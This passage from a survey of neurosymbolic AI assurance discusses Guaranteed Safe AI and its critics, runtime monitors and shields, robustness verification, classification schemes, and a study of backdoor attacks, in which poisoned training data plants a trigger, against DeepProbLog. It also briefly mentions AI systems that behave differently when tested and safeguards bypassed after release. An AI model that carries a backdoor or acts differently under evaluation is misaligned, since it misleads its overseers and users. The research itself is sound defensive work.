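*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for far more capable systems. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to show that the system or its output meets the specification according to the world model, for example with a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs take effect only after the verifier approves them.

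They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. A system might also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

The main difficulty is the world model. Engineers can write one by hand for an aircraft controller, but an AI system that advises people can affect almost anything. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. For example, engineers verified the landing software of the Perseverance Mars rover, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing. Predicting exactly whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, with its trillions of cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple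 cell. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time analysing specific threats directly.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, it can be true that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees even if nobody can predict the temperature. The tank's abstraction works the same way, since it allows any inflow between 1 and 2 litres a second. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way too, by specifying a range of possible behaviour and requiring the system to be safe for all of it. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them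 explicit.

But allowing for a wide range of possibilities can leave the system with no safe strategy. If the tank's inflow could reach 40 litres a second, three seconds could bring in 120 litres, more than the tank holds. The shield could then never open the valve, but the tank might run dry with the valve closed. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that useful models of this kind are feasible for complex systems, and another critic in the comments on Ammann's post asks how anyone would build one of human psychology. A shield whose model allowed for everything a person might do after reading a message would probably block most messages. This seems to be the strongest objection to the more ambitious versions of the proposal, and the reply doesn't show how to overcome it.

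This objection is weaker when designers can restrict the actions themselves. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, gives the example of a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The checker then only has to look up each sequence, not simulate its effects on the body. The board still has to judge which sequences are harmless, but it can do so in advance and leave out any it is unsure about.

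A guarantee also weakens over time, because a small chance that the model is wrong at each step adds up over a long plan. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying systems for short periods and comparing the model's predictions with events as they happen. If the predictions don't match, a simpler backup controller would take over rather than the system shutting down, since switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous.

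Hatfield-Dodds supports such monitoring but says it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring can reveal when it is wrong. A monitor on the water tank could detect the leak as soon as the level fell by more than a litre in a second, though the backup controller would then need a way to refill the tank faster than it was draining.

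## What the designs offer in interpretability, checkability and robustness

The water-tank shield has rules that anyone can read and a proof that the tank never overflows, but a faulty gauge can still lead to an overflow. A system can therefore be interpretable and checkable without being robust, though discussions of trustworthy AI often don't distinguish these properties. A system is interpretable to the extent that a person can see why it gave an answer. It is checkable if an independent procedure can confirm the answer or some property of the system, and robust if it stays correct when its inputs change.

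A machine-written Lean proof of several hundred pages is checkable even if nobody can follow it. A temperature alarm that follows a written rule is interpretable and checkable, but a noisy sensor makes it switch on and off. A network trained on a wide range of photographs may cope well with fog and blur without giving reasons or proofs for its outputs.

| Design | What people can read | What a procedure can check | Where assurance first ends |
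|---|---|---|---|
| Differentiable Tree Machine, which rearranges trees stored in vectors | The sequence of tree operations | Each operation | The transformer's choice of operations |
| Language model without tools | Its written reasoning | Single answers, by outside means | The first step of reasoning |
| KBANN, which compiles rules into a network | The rules before and after training | How often the extracted rules agree with the network | Cases where they disagree, including most of the network's errors |
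| Semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which penalize broken rules in training | The rules, but not how the network follows them | Whether a given output obeys the rules | The next input |
| Output layers that enforce rules | The rules | That every output obeys them | The choice among permitted outputs |
| DeepProbLog, a logic program that gets facts from a network | The concepts and the derivation | The step from concepts to answer | What the concepts refer to |
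| AlphaGeometry, whose language model proposes points to a deduction engine | The formal problem and the proof | Each deduction | The translation of the problem |
| Language model with a solver | The formulas | The step from formulas to answer | Whether the formulas match the text |
| Language model with a proof checker | The formal statement, and short proofs | Every step of the proof | Whether the statement means what people intended |
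| Shield around a learned controller | The safety rules and the model of the environment | That permitted actions are safe in the model | The sensors and the model |

In the last five rows, the assurance does not cover the step that converts outside input, such as an image, a sentence or a gauge reading, into symbols.

### Do symbolic explanations help people?

There is still little direct evidence on whether explanations help the people who use them. Researchers have more often studied whether an explanation matches the model. Stan and colleagues recommend user studies, or tests designed around auditors, wherever the stakes are high.

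How well readable rules can imitate a neural network depends on the data. For tables of named quantities, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, short rule lists and small decision trees often imitate the network closely. For image networks, the extracted rules either become too long to read or cover only a small region of inputs.

Designs with built-in symbols avoid extraction but can mislead in other ways. Stan and colleagues list "concept leakage" among the limits of models that predict named concepts first. Suppose such a model is driving a car and outputs exactly 0.7 for "pedestrian" whenever the car should turn left. The next stage can use that number as a code for "left", while a person reading the output would think only that a pedestrian is fairly likely. Degrees of truth, as in Logic Tensor Networks, can also mislead a reader because they don't follow ordinary logic exactly.

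*On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of readable symbols exposing a fault. The researchers tested Scallop, the relative of DeepProbLog that keeps only the most likely proofs, on Pathfinder, a task that asks whether a line connects two dots. A network had to identify where the dots were and which neighbouring points were joined, and a program then looked for a path. When the researchers plotted the network's outputs over the images, they found nearly the same circuit in the same place every time. The model was switching a single dot on or off to signal its answer. Its accuracy was 73%, the same as that of an ordinary network, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

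This is good evidence that experts can find a reasoning shortcut by looking at the symbols, but weaker evidence that a driver or a loan applicant would benefit. Elsewhere in the study, Richards and colleagues rank Scallop as more interpretable because it has intermediate symbols, without measuring anyone's understanding. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, use separate labels for benefits that a study measured, proved within a stated scope, merely claimed or did not evaluate. Under these labels, Scallop's ranking is closer to a claimed benefit than a measured one.

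The difference also matters legally. Stan and colleagues connect rule-based explanations to the European Union's AI Act, which requires information that helps users interpret high-risk systems, and to US requirements that lenders explain why they refused credit. A rule list can supply such a reason for every decision. But if the rules only approximate a network and reproduce few of its errors, as happened with KBANN, the stated reason is least reliable when the network is wrong, which is when an applicant has most cause to contest the decision.

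### Checking a module and checking the whole

A separate symbolic module is easier to verify because it has few possible inputs, or inputs with a simple structure. The rule "brake if there is a red light or a car in front" has two conditions, so a program can check all four cases. Even a small colour image of 240 × 320 pixels consists of 230,400 numbers, so there are too many possible images to check them all.

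Separation also makes parts easier to replace. A developer who installs a better traffic-light detector has to test the new detector but doesn't have to retest the rule. A new language model can write proofs for Lean without any change to Lean's kernel. This advantage is lost if training has also adjusted the second stage to fit the old detector's typical outputs.

A verified module can still receive false facts. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) criticize industrial systems assembled from separately designed modules because errors pass from one module to the next and the overall behaviour has no guarantee. The paper's four principles are reasoning, assurances, interfacing (whether people and modules can exchange information in a form that both can use) and learning.

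For assurances, Chiatti and colleagues start from an explicit requirement. It may concern safety ("never enter an unsafe state"), performance ("reach the goal within a given time") or reliability ("reach the goal from any of these starting points"). They then place systems on a scale with five positions:

1. The system needs outside validation, because its training included no requirement.
2. Training relaxes the requirement into a penalty.
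3. The system handles some constraints softly and others strictly.
4. A procedure verifies the system or its outputs after training.
5. The design itself guarantees the requirement.

A language model without tools belongs at the first position, semantic loss at the second, and a Lean check of a finished proof at the fourth. The scale is qualitative, and a high position is only as valuable as the requirement it applies to. For example, a guarantee that a car never brakes and accelerates at once is less useful than good evidence that it stops at red lights.

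### Verifying a network and its rules together

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification*, check the joined system. They ask whether any small change to an image could change the result of the reasoning that follows. Their method has three steps:

1. It lets every pixel vary by up to a small amount ε and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each unit could take.
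2. This gives a range for each network output, such as 0.3 to 0.4 for "red light".
3. It puts these ranges through the arithmetic circuit compiled from the rules, which gives a range for the final probability.

In their driving example, one network estimates the probabilities of a red light (r) and of a car in front (c). Another estimates the probabilities of braking (b) and accelerating (a), which add up to 1. The rules say that the car must brake if there is a red light or a car in front. The probability that the outputs obey them is

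P = b + a(1 − r)(1 − c).

The method certifies an image if P stays above 0.5 for every permitted change. Suppose r is at most 0.4 and c at most 0.2, while b ranges from 0.6 to 0.9 and a from 0.1 to 0.4. P is then at least 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.648, so the method certifies the image.

If a and b both range from 0.3 to 0.7, the same calculation gives 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.48 = 0.444, and the image fails. But a and b add up to 1, so they cannot both be 0.3, and P is at least 0.636. The method doesn't account for this constraint, so it rejects a safe image. Its certificates are sound, but a missing certificate doesn't prove that a harmful change exists.

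Exact bounds would avoid some of these rejections but require much more computation. In the worst case, an exact method has to try every combination of the ranges' endpoints, which is about two million combinations for 21 concepts. Manginas and colleagues compared their approximation with a version that used a solver for the circuit, testing both on sums of handwritten digits with ε = 0.001.

| Digits to add | Certified, approximate circuit bounds | Certified, exact circuit bounds |
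|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The approximation lost very little. With ε at 0.01, the solver version could not certify any five-digit sum in 72 hours, while the approximate version finished. Marabou, an exact verifier, took 314 seconds per image for the digit network alone.

Most of the decline down the table comes from perception. If about 95.2% of individual digits pass and the digits are independent, all five will pass 78% of the time, which nearly matches the result with exact circuit bounds.

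The driving test used real dashcam images and two six-layer networks, and each image took less than a tenth of a second.

| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0.00% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The certificates therefore cover only changes far smaller than those rain or dusk would cause. Manginas and colleagues expect networks trained specifically for verification to tolerate larger changes.

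The rules also test only whether the two networks agree. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, r and c are both near 0 and P is near 1. The verifier can then certify that the rules hold even though the car drives through the light.

### Robustness depends on the task

Richards and colleagues compared Scallop with ordinary networks that processed the images or sounds in the same way but differed in the later steps. They measured what share of its accuracy each system lost when an attacker with full knowledge of the system made tiny changes to the input to cause errors, and when the images had ordinary defects such as fog or blur. The Scallop figures below are for the version that keeps three proofs.

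| Task | Accuracy: neural / Scallop | Lost under attack: neural / Scallop | Lost to defects: neural / Scallop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two digits | 98% / 99% | 8% / 5% | 38% / 20% |
| Add five digits | 28% / 96% | 99% / 10% | 58% / 48% |
| Count the 3s and 4s among five digits | 98% / 98% | 31% / 9% | 28% / 15% |
| Classify photographs (CIFAR-10) | 77% / 71% | 97% / 94% | 20% / 19% |
| Identify leaves | 86% / 82% | 60% / 71% | 30% / 30% |
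| Decide whether two dots are connected (Pathfinder) | 73% / 73% | 71% / 99% | Not tested |
| Recognize spoken words | 86% / 85% | 66% / 87% | Not tested |

The attacks differed in strength from task to task, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The second row is also weak evidence about robustness, since the neural system had never learned to add five digits. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer test because both systems did equally well on clean images. Under attack, Scallop lost less than a third as much accuracy as the neural system. This is probably because the neural system has to learn both to read digits and to count, and an attacker can exploit flaws in either. Scallop counts with a fixed program, so only its digit reading is open to attack.

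For photographs, the program combined 11 concepts, such as "is transportation" and "has wheels". These are true of the object but not always visible. An aeroplane in flight, for example, has usually retracted its wheels. The program could not compensate for concepts that the network detected poorly, and on foggy or blurred images the neural system still scored higher, at about 62% versus 58%.

The symbolic version did clearly worse under attack on Pathfinder and on speech. On Pathfinder, its answer depended on one meaningless dot, which gave an attacker an easy target. For speech, the network had to output 144 facts about which sound came in which position, and a program assembled them into one of 13 words. The extra intermediate outputs may have created more places for a small error to start, though Richards and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

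Input can also vary by speaker. The accuracy gap between well-represented and poorly represented groups of speakers was 6.5 percentage points for the neural system, 11.2 for Scallop with three proofs and 2.6 for Scallop with twenty. The number of proofs may therefore affect this gap, although it made little difference to most of the other measures.

### What rules can block

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, studied attacks in which someone tampers with a tenth of the training data. The trained system then behaves normally until a hidden mark in the image triggers an answer the attacker chose. They compared DeepProbLog with matched neural networks on several tasks, including arithmetic with one handwritten digit and one number supplied as a reliable fact.

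For addition, three of the four attacks tested worked on the neural network at least 84% of the time, but on DeepProbLog at most about 10% of the time. The fourth was ineffective against both. To make DeepProbLog produce the sum 13, for example, an attack has to make it misread the digit as 13 minus the supplied number. A mark that always makes it classify the digit as an 8 gives 13 only when the supplied number is 5, which is one case in ten.

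In multiplication, this protection depended on which answer the attacker wanted. No two digits multiply to 13, so none of the attacks aimed at 13 succeeded against DeepProbLog. But anything times 0 is 0, and attacks aimed at 0 succeeded more than 90% of the time, about as often as against the neural network. The tampering had still trained the digit classifier to misread marked images. The rules only determined which misreadings could produce the attacker's answer, and they gave little protection when the attacker would accept any wrong answer.

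The protection also relied on a fact that the attacker could not change. When all the concepts come from the same image, as in a driving scene, the rules exclude only outputs that no combination of concepts could produce.

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (2025) compares LINC, in which a language model writes formulas for a prover, with language models that reason in words. When the premises contradicted real-world facts, LINC's score fell by less than five percentage points with every model tested, while the scores of the purely neural methods generally fell by more than ten. Step-by-step reasoning also held up with three of the five models. However, the neural methods generally scored higher than LINC on both the ordinary and the altered problems, so a user who wants the most correct answers could reasonably choose them despite their lower stability.

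### Training together or checking separately

Joint training lets a system learn concepts from final answers, so it needs fewer labels. Separate training needs labels for each concept, but it lets developers directly test what each output means. The usual argument is that getting more of one advantage means giving up some of the other.

A known rule that ties the answer closely to the concepts can greatly reduce the training data a model needs. With 5% of the training data, Richards and colleagues' Scallop model added three digits correctly 92% of the time, compared with 18% for the neural network. On photographs, with the same share of data, Scallop scored 30% and the neural network 41%. A developer with a loose or incomplete rule may therefore accept the risk of shortcuts and still need as much data.

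Sinha and colleagues explain that most frameworks, including DeepProbLog in its usual form, compute one error from the final output, while DomiKnowS lets a developer attach a separate error to every concept and train them all together with the task. This keeps joint training and adds a check on what the concepts mean, but it requires concept labels and sometimes makes actions slightly less accurate, as with DeepProbLog on the dashcam images.

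Manginas and colleagues trained the networks in their driving system on labelled concepts and actions, then verified them jointly with the rules. Networks and rules can therefore be verified together without being trained together. Joint training doesn't prevent separate testing either, since anyone with labelled digits can test the classifier inside DeepProbLog on its own.

The evidence more clearly supports a trade-off between the cost of labels and confidence in the concepts than one between joint training itself and checking. A direct test would train the same system with and without joint training, on the same label budget, and compare how many cases a verifier can certify and how often the concepts are correct. Neither Richards and colleagues nor Manginas and colleagues ran that comparison.

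## Where the classifications disagree

Researchers can't compare families of designs until they agree on which family each system belongs to. Published classification schemes disagree even about well-known systems, including the four in the table. Asterisks mark entries derived by applying a scheme's definitions to the system, and the other entries come from published surveys.

| System | Hilario and McGarry and colleagues | Bader and Hitzler | Kautz's types | Schmid |
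|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN, which compiles rules into a network | Translational hybrid | Integrated | Type 5* | Transformational |
| Logic Tensor Networks, which train a network to satisfy rules | Translational hybrid* | Integrated* | Type 5, or both 4 and 5 | Transformational |
| DeepProbLog, a logic program that calls a network | Functional hybrid* | Hybrid* | Type 2 | Transformational |
| Logic-LM, a language model that writes formulas for a solver | Functional hybrid* | Hybrid* | None | Outside the scheme* |

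### What "hybrid" means

Some of the disagreement is only about words. Hilario used "hybrid" for systems that keep rules and networks in distinct forms. McGarry and colleagues objected that the term was uninformative, because all the systems she described were hybrids, and they called her unified systems "unified hybrid systems". Bader and Hitzler narrowed the term. They call a system hybrid only if separate techniques work side by side, and integrated if its symbolic processing emerges from a neural network. Their integrated class covers Hilario's unified and translational systems.

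CONSYDERR, which links a level of concepts to a level of microfeatures, is a hybrid in McGarry's classification but not in Hilario's. KBANN is a hybrid in Hilario's but not in Bader and Hitzler's. Nobody disputes how either system works, but Hilario's classification of KBANN reflects the rules that go into it and come out again, while Bader and Hitzler's reflects the network that does the processing in between.

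The term "transformational" has also changed meaning. In Medsker's 1994 scheme, it described a project whose developers built both a rule-based system and a neural network for the same job to see which was more efficient. McGarry and colleagues doubted that this was a hybrid, and used the term for translation between rules and networks.

### Kautz's six types

The computer scientist Henry Kautz presented the best-known recent scheme in a lecture in 2020. Square brackets in his notation mean that one part works inside another. DeLong, Fernández Mir and Fleuriot (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, define the types roughly like this:

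1. **Symbolic Neuro symbolic:** a network takes in symbols and produces other symbols.
2. **Symbolic[Neuro]:** a symbolic program consults a network while it reasons, for example to estimate how good an option is.
3. **Neuro | Symbolic:** a network and a symbolic module solve complementary tasks and communicate frequently.
4. **Neuro: Symbolic → Neuro:** developers put symbolic knowledge into the network's training set.
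5. **Neuro with "Symbolic" as a subscript:** rules provide a template for the network's structure.
6. **Neuro[Symbolic]:** a neural engine can reason logically at certain points.

Even the number of types is uncertain, since *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021) counts only five in the same lecture. The surveys differ more in how they interpret the individual types. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) presents the types as a scale of increasing maturity, while *Mapping the Neuro-Symbolic Landscape* (Fenske, Schellhorn and colleagues) matches them to its own patterns. The surveys disagree most about types 3 and 6.

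| Survey | Type 3 | Type 6 |
|---|---|---|
| DeLong and colleagues | The parts guide each other through frequent messages | A network that can reason logically at certain points |
| Mättas and colleagues | A cascade, in which the symbolic stage uses the network's output | A network with symbolic reasoning steps in its architecture |
| Scaraggi and colleagues | The parts work in parallel | An ideal that no system had reached, according to Kautz |
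| Fenske and colleagues | A loop in which both parts refine a shared state | A network that calls a symbolic module, which is rare |

The 1990s vibration analyser, whose network passed its results to rules, fits type 3 only if that type is defined as a cascade. The disagreement about type 6 is even wider. In a signed review of Fenske and colleagues' manuscript, van Krieken points out that networks calling symbolic modules are now the most common case, because language models call tools.

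The maturity scale is also a poor guide to what systems can do. Conventional neural networks are at the bottom, yet a language model without tools reached the gold-medal score at the 2025 mathematical olympiad. A higher type shows at most that the parts are more closely integrated.

Kautz's types don't separate methods cleanly either. DeLong and colleagues sorted methods for reasoning over knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, into three categories, each of which resembled two of Kautz's types. Scaraggi and colleagues put Logic Tensor Networks in type 5, while Fenske and colleagues put them in both 4 and 5 because the method's formulas act as fixed calculations inside the network and also supply the training objective.

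### Describing systems along several dimensions

Bader and Hitzler had already objected in 2005 to schemes that put each system at a single point in a tree. Because some design decisions are largely independent of one another, they proposed eight questions grouped along three axes.

| Axis | Questions |
|---|---|
| Interrelation | Integrated or hybrid? Modelled on biological neurons or not? Local or distributed representation? Standard or non-standard network? |
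| Language | Logic, or other symbolic structures such as grammars? Propositional or first-order logic? |
| Usage | Mainly extracting knowledge or representing it? Mainly learning or reasoning? |

KBANN and SHRUTI are both classified as integrated, but this label is much less informative than the kind of network and logic each one uses. KBANN uses a standard network and propositional logic, while SHRUTI, which binds fillers to roles by timing, uses non-standard units and a fragment of first-order logic.

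The questions in Bader and Hitzler's scheme are less independent in practice than on paper. They found that structured knowledge is generally easier to represent in non-standard networks, but that such networks often lose powerful learning methods. A designer who chooses a non-standard network such as SHRUTI therefore often has fewer of these methods to choose from. The scheme is also of little use for classifying hybrids, because Bader and Hitzler surveyed only integrated systems.

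Recent work supports describing systems in more than one way. Mättas and colleagues classify each paper by its goal, the kind of interface between the neural and symbolic parts, and the interface's role in the system. They accepted 313 combinations of these from 152 papers, an average of about two per paper.

Design patterns avoid classes altogether. *A Boxology of Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2019) introduced diagrams with ovals for algorithms and boxes for the data they use and produce. Van Bekkum and colleagues extended this notation in *Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2021). Designers can combine small patterns into larger ones, so a complicated system doesn't have to fit a single category. *Enhancing Medical Learning and Reasoning Systems* (2024) prefers this approach to Kautz's types because the types don't describe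 the architecture in detail.

The diagrams can still hide important differences. DeepProbLog turns images into statements about digits and then deduces a sum, while Logic-LM turns text into formulas and then deduces an answer. Both diagrams would run from data through a learned model to symbols, then through a reasoner to a result. They would not show that DeepProbLog passes probabilities to the reasoner and learns from errors in the final answer, unless the designer also drew the training process.

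Van Bekkum and colleagues tried their notation on two use cases and found that it could describe rather complex systems. They also expect systems designed this way to be easier to understand, more reliable and more predictable, but successfully describing a system is not evidence of that.

### Schmid's revision of 2026

Schmid keeps McGarry's unified and transformational classes and removes the modular one, since he considers modules a universal design principle. He also admits learning methods other than neural networks, and he adds subclasses:

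| Class | Subclass | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unified | Integrative: one technique works inseparably inside another | CONSYDERR, SC-NET |
| Unified | Fuzzy-based: degrees of truth link learning and rules | ANFIS |
| Unified | Embedding-based: knowledge enters a language model as vectors | KnowBERT |
| Transformational | One-way | TREPAN, which extracts a decision tree from a network |
| Transformational | Two-way | KBANN, Logic Tensor Networks, DeepProbLog |

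The last row is the hardest to defend. Schmid defines a transformational system as one that can convert between a learned representation and a knowledge base. KBANN clearly does this in both directions. Logic Tensor Networks turn rules into a training objective, and users can ask how true a formula is, but the system doesn't write out the rules its network has learned. DeepProbLog keeps both its classifier and its logic program in use, so it converts neither. Probabilities and error signals travel both ways between them, which may be what Schmid has in mind, though he gives no reason for the placement. Logic Tensor Networks would also fit the fuzzy-based subclass, because they compute with degrees of truth.

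To support removing modular systems, Schmid cites AlphaGo, which combines two kinds of learning with tree search, and ChatGPT, which combines two kinds of training. He describes such systems as not primarily hybrid. But AlphaGo is the usual example of Kautz's type 2, and ChatGPT's two kinds of training both act on a neural network. Nearly every large system has modules, but it still matters whether one of them is a logic engine. The revision leaves out AlphaGeometry, shields and proof checkers, where the possible guarantees depend on how the modules are joined.

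### Coupling is several questions

The terms "tight" and "loose" coupling cause similar problems because they combine properties that can vary independently. In an early example, McGarry and colleagues called the vibration analyser passively coupled, which fits its one-way flow of results but not the function calls that joined its modules.

Five questions give a clearer picture of four later systems:

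| Question | Semantic loss | DeepProbLog | AlphaGeometry | Logic-LM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do the parts communicate? | At every training step, but never in use | Once per question | After every round of proposed points | Once per problem, or more if the solver reports errors |
| In what form? | Probabilities | Probabilities | Text describing points and facts | Formulas, answers and error messages |
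| Do gradients pass between them? | Yes | Yes, in training | No | No |
| Can developers replace one part alone? | No, a new rule requires retraining | Often, if the concepts mean what they should | Yes, a heuristic can propose points instead | Yes, if the formal language stays the same |
| Does the coupling differ between training and use? | Yes, the rule is gone after training | Partly, since gradients pass only in training | Yes, the engine first writes training examples and later takes turns with the model | The two parts have no joint training |

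No single scale can rank these systems by how tightly their neural and symbolic parts are coupled. AlphaGeometry's parts exchange information more often than DeepProbLog's, but only DeepProbLog can trace an error in the answer back to the network. In semantic loss and A-NeSI, the coupling also changes between training and use.

A developer who reads only that a system is "tightly coupled" can't tell whether the system can learn its concepts from final answers, or how much of it needs retraining and retesting after an update.

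### Are language models with tools neurosymbolic?

The most consequential disagreement is over whether language models that call tools count as neurosymbolic. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus claims the 2025 progress of OpenAI's and xAI's models as a success for neurosymbolic AI. The symbolic parts he counts are code interpreters and the symbolic scaffolding that developers build around a model.

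His reason is that neural networks learn well but generalize poorly, while symbolic systems generalize well but learn poorly. By symbolic systems he means algorithms, equations and computer code, in which people can explicitly specify variables and operations on them. A model that writes a program and has an interpreter run it therefore uses each for what it does best. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a good hybrid as the right set of tools for a given job. He cites a system that used nearly a hundred times less energy than the alternative, but notes that it was purpose-built and that the approach won't solve every problem. Kautz takes a similar view, and *Neurosymbolic Reasoning*, a University of Virginia page about his research, describes the work as giving language models formal reasoning tools.

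Mättas and colleagues define neurosymbolic methods more narrowly. They require an explicit symbolic representation with defined operations that directly constrain, check or take part in training or inference. They treat document retrieval, tool calls and reasoning written in ordinary language as "adjacent". Their survey collects evidence about what joining neural and symbolic parts achieves, and including every chatbot that can search the web would make it hard to draw conclusions from that evidence.

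The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Mättas and colleagues make an exception when a model produces something like a program, query or proof and an explicit procedure runs or checks it. Marcus's main example, the code interpreter, meets this condition, and so do Logic-LM and Lean. The two sides still disagree about retrieval, simpler tool calls and scaffolding.

Neither boundary is sharp. Read literally, Marcus's description of symbolic systems covers all ordinary software, including the program that runs a neural network. A calculator call such as "multiply(17, 23)" is an expression with a fixed form that a program executes, so it could fall under the exception, even though Mättas and colleagues list function calls as adjacent. A commenter on Marcus's site proposed a stricter test, under which a neurosymbolic system would need a stable and reliable model of the world in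 code. The commenter argued that code a model produces by trial and error only constrains an unpredictable system.

The label matters because people use it to judge who is right in a larger argument. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue against the idea that scaling up networks is enough. Scientific American quotes two opponents of the neurosymbolic approach. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, called it "incompatible" with the way networks learn, and Richard Sutton said that adding a "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". If interpreters count as neurosymbolic, the success of models that use them seems to support Marcus. It doesn't refute Sutton's objection to building in hand-written knowledge of the problem, though, because a general-purpose interpreter contains none.

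It is more useful to ask what the symbolic module contributed than whether the system counts as neurosymbolic. Some of the programs that reasoning models wrote for solvers only printed an answer the model had already chosen. These programs meet the condition for the label, since each is an executable object that an explicit procedure runs, but the solver did none of the reasoning. Running the same model with and without the tool would show how much the tool adds.

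### Attempts at a formal definition

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining neurosymbolic AI*, complain that the field has an "alphabet soup" of systems but no generally accepted definition of neurosymbolic models or inference. Their own definition combines logic with a weighting component they call belief. In a talk summarized in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), De Raedt gives the underlying recipe, which is to start with a logic, add a probabilistic interpretation, and let neural networks supply some of the predicates.

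The digit example from DeepProbLog fits this recipe well. Logic selects the pairs of digits that add up to 2, the classifier's probabilities are the beliefs, and the answer is the total weight of the selected pairs. Semantic loss also fits, since it uses the same kind of sum. Logic Tensor Networks fit only if "probability" includes degrees of truth, and De Raedt interprets the word broadly. The recipe fits a proof checker much less well. Lean accepts or rejects a proof without weighing alternatives, and the network proposes steps instead of supplying predicates.

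Fenske and colleagues try to cover more ground with four dimensions: the symbolic language, the meaning of its expressions, the method of inference, and the way the parts are joined. For the last of these they define three basic patterns:

- **Nesting:** one part calls the other and uses its output.
- **Co-routine:** the parts repeatedly revise a shared state.
- **Compilation:** developers translate one part before deployment into something the other can use, such as a penalty, training data or a fixed calculation.

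Their main advance is to connect these patterns to the kind of value that passes between the parts. A classifier that outputs probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 can feed directly into DeepProbLog, which takes probabilities as input. Tirri's expert system needs a definite fact, so someone has to add a step that picks one digit and discards the rest. Informal diagrams usually leave out this step, although it determines whether the system can keep track of its uncertainty.

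The patterns are less clear about which part is in charge. Leaving out the mathematics for probabilities, nesting has the form

result = g(x, f(z)),

where f runs first and g uses its output. When a logic program calls a network, f is the network. In Logic-LM, f is also a network, since the language model writes a formula that the solver then evaluates. Fenske and colleagues nevertheless class Logic-LM with networks that call symbolic modules. van Krieken makes a related criticism, that their definitions of the two kinds of nesting are equivalent except for which part has the label "neural".

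He rated the manuscript "good" overall and found its three patterns more interesting than Kautz's types, on which the section partly relies. But he judged the formal treatment uneven and the claim to cover every architecture in the literature far too strong. He also disputed how some systems were classified. The paper presents A-NeSI, his own system, as compilation before deployment, but its second network can also learn alongside the classifier. He denied that Logic Tensor Networks generalize semantic loss, because the two compute very different quantities.

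The framework also covers only symbolic parts that use logic, not programs or automata. It therefore can't yet describe a language model that writes Python, which is one of the main cases in the dispute over tools. The framework describes differences between systems more precisely than it explains which ones matter, and Fenske and colleagues leave a method for comparing the strengths of two systems to future work.

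### What a classification is still good for

A rough classification helps researchers find related work and explain a design to people from another field. It can also remind developers of options, such as enforcing a rule when the system runs instead of only penalizing violations during training. These uses don't require every system to fit exactly one class or all researchers to use the same scheme.

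The most useful distinctions for choosing a design are those that predict how a system can fail. One is whether the system still enforces its rules after training. A network trained with semantic loss can still break its rules in use, while a layer that enforces them prevents this.

Kautz's type 2 includes both DeepProbLog, whose network supplies facts, and AlphaGo, whose network only makes suggestions. If DeepProbLog's network misreads a digit, the program can compute a wrong sum even though its arithmetic is valid. A bad estimate from AlphaGo's network leads at worst to a weak move, because the search considers only legal moves.
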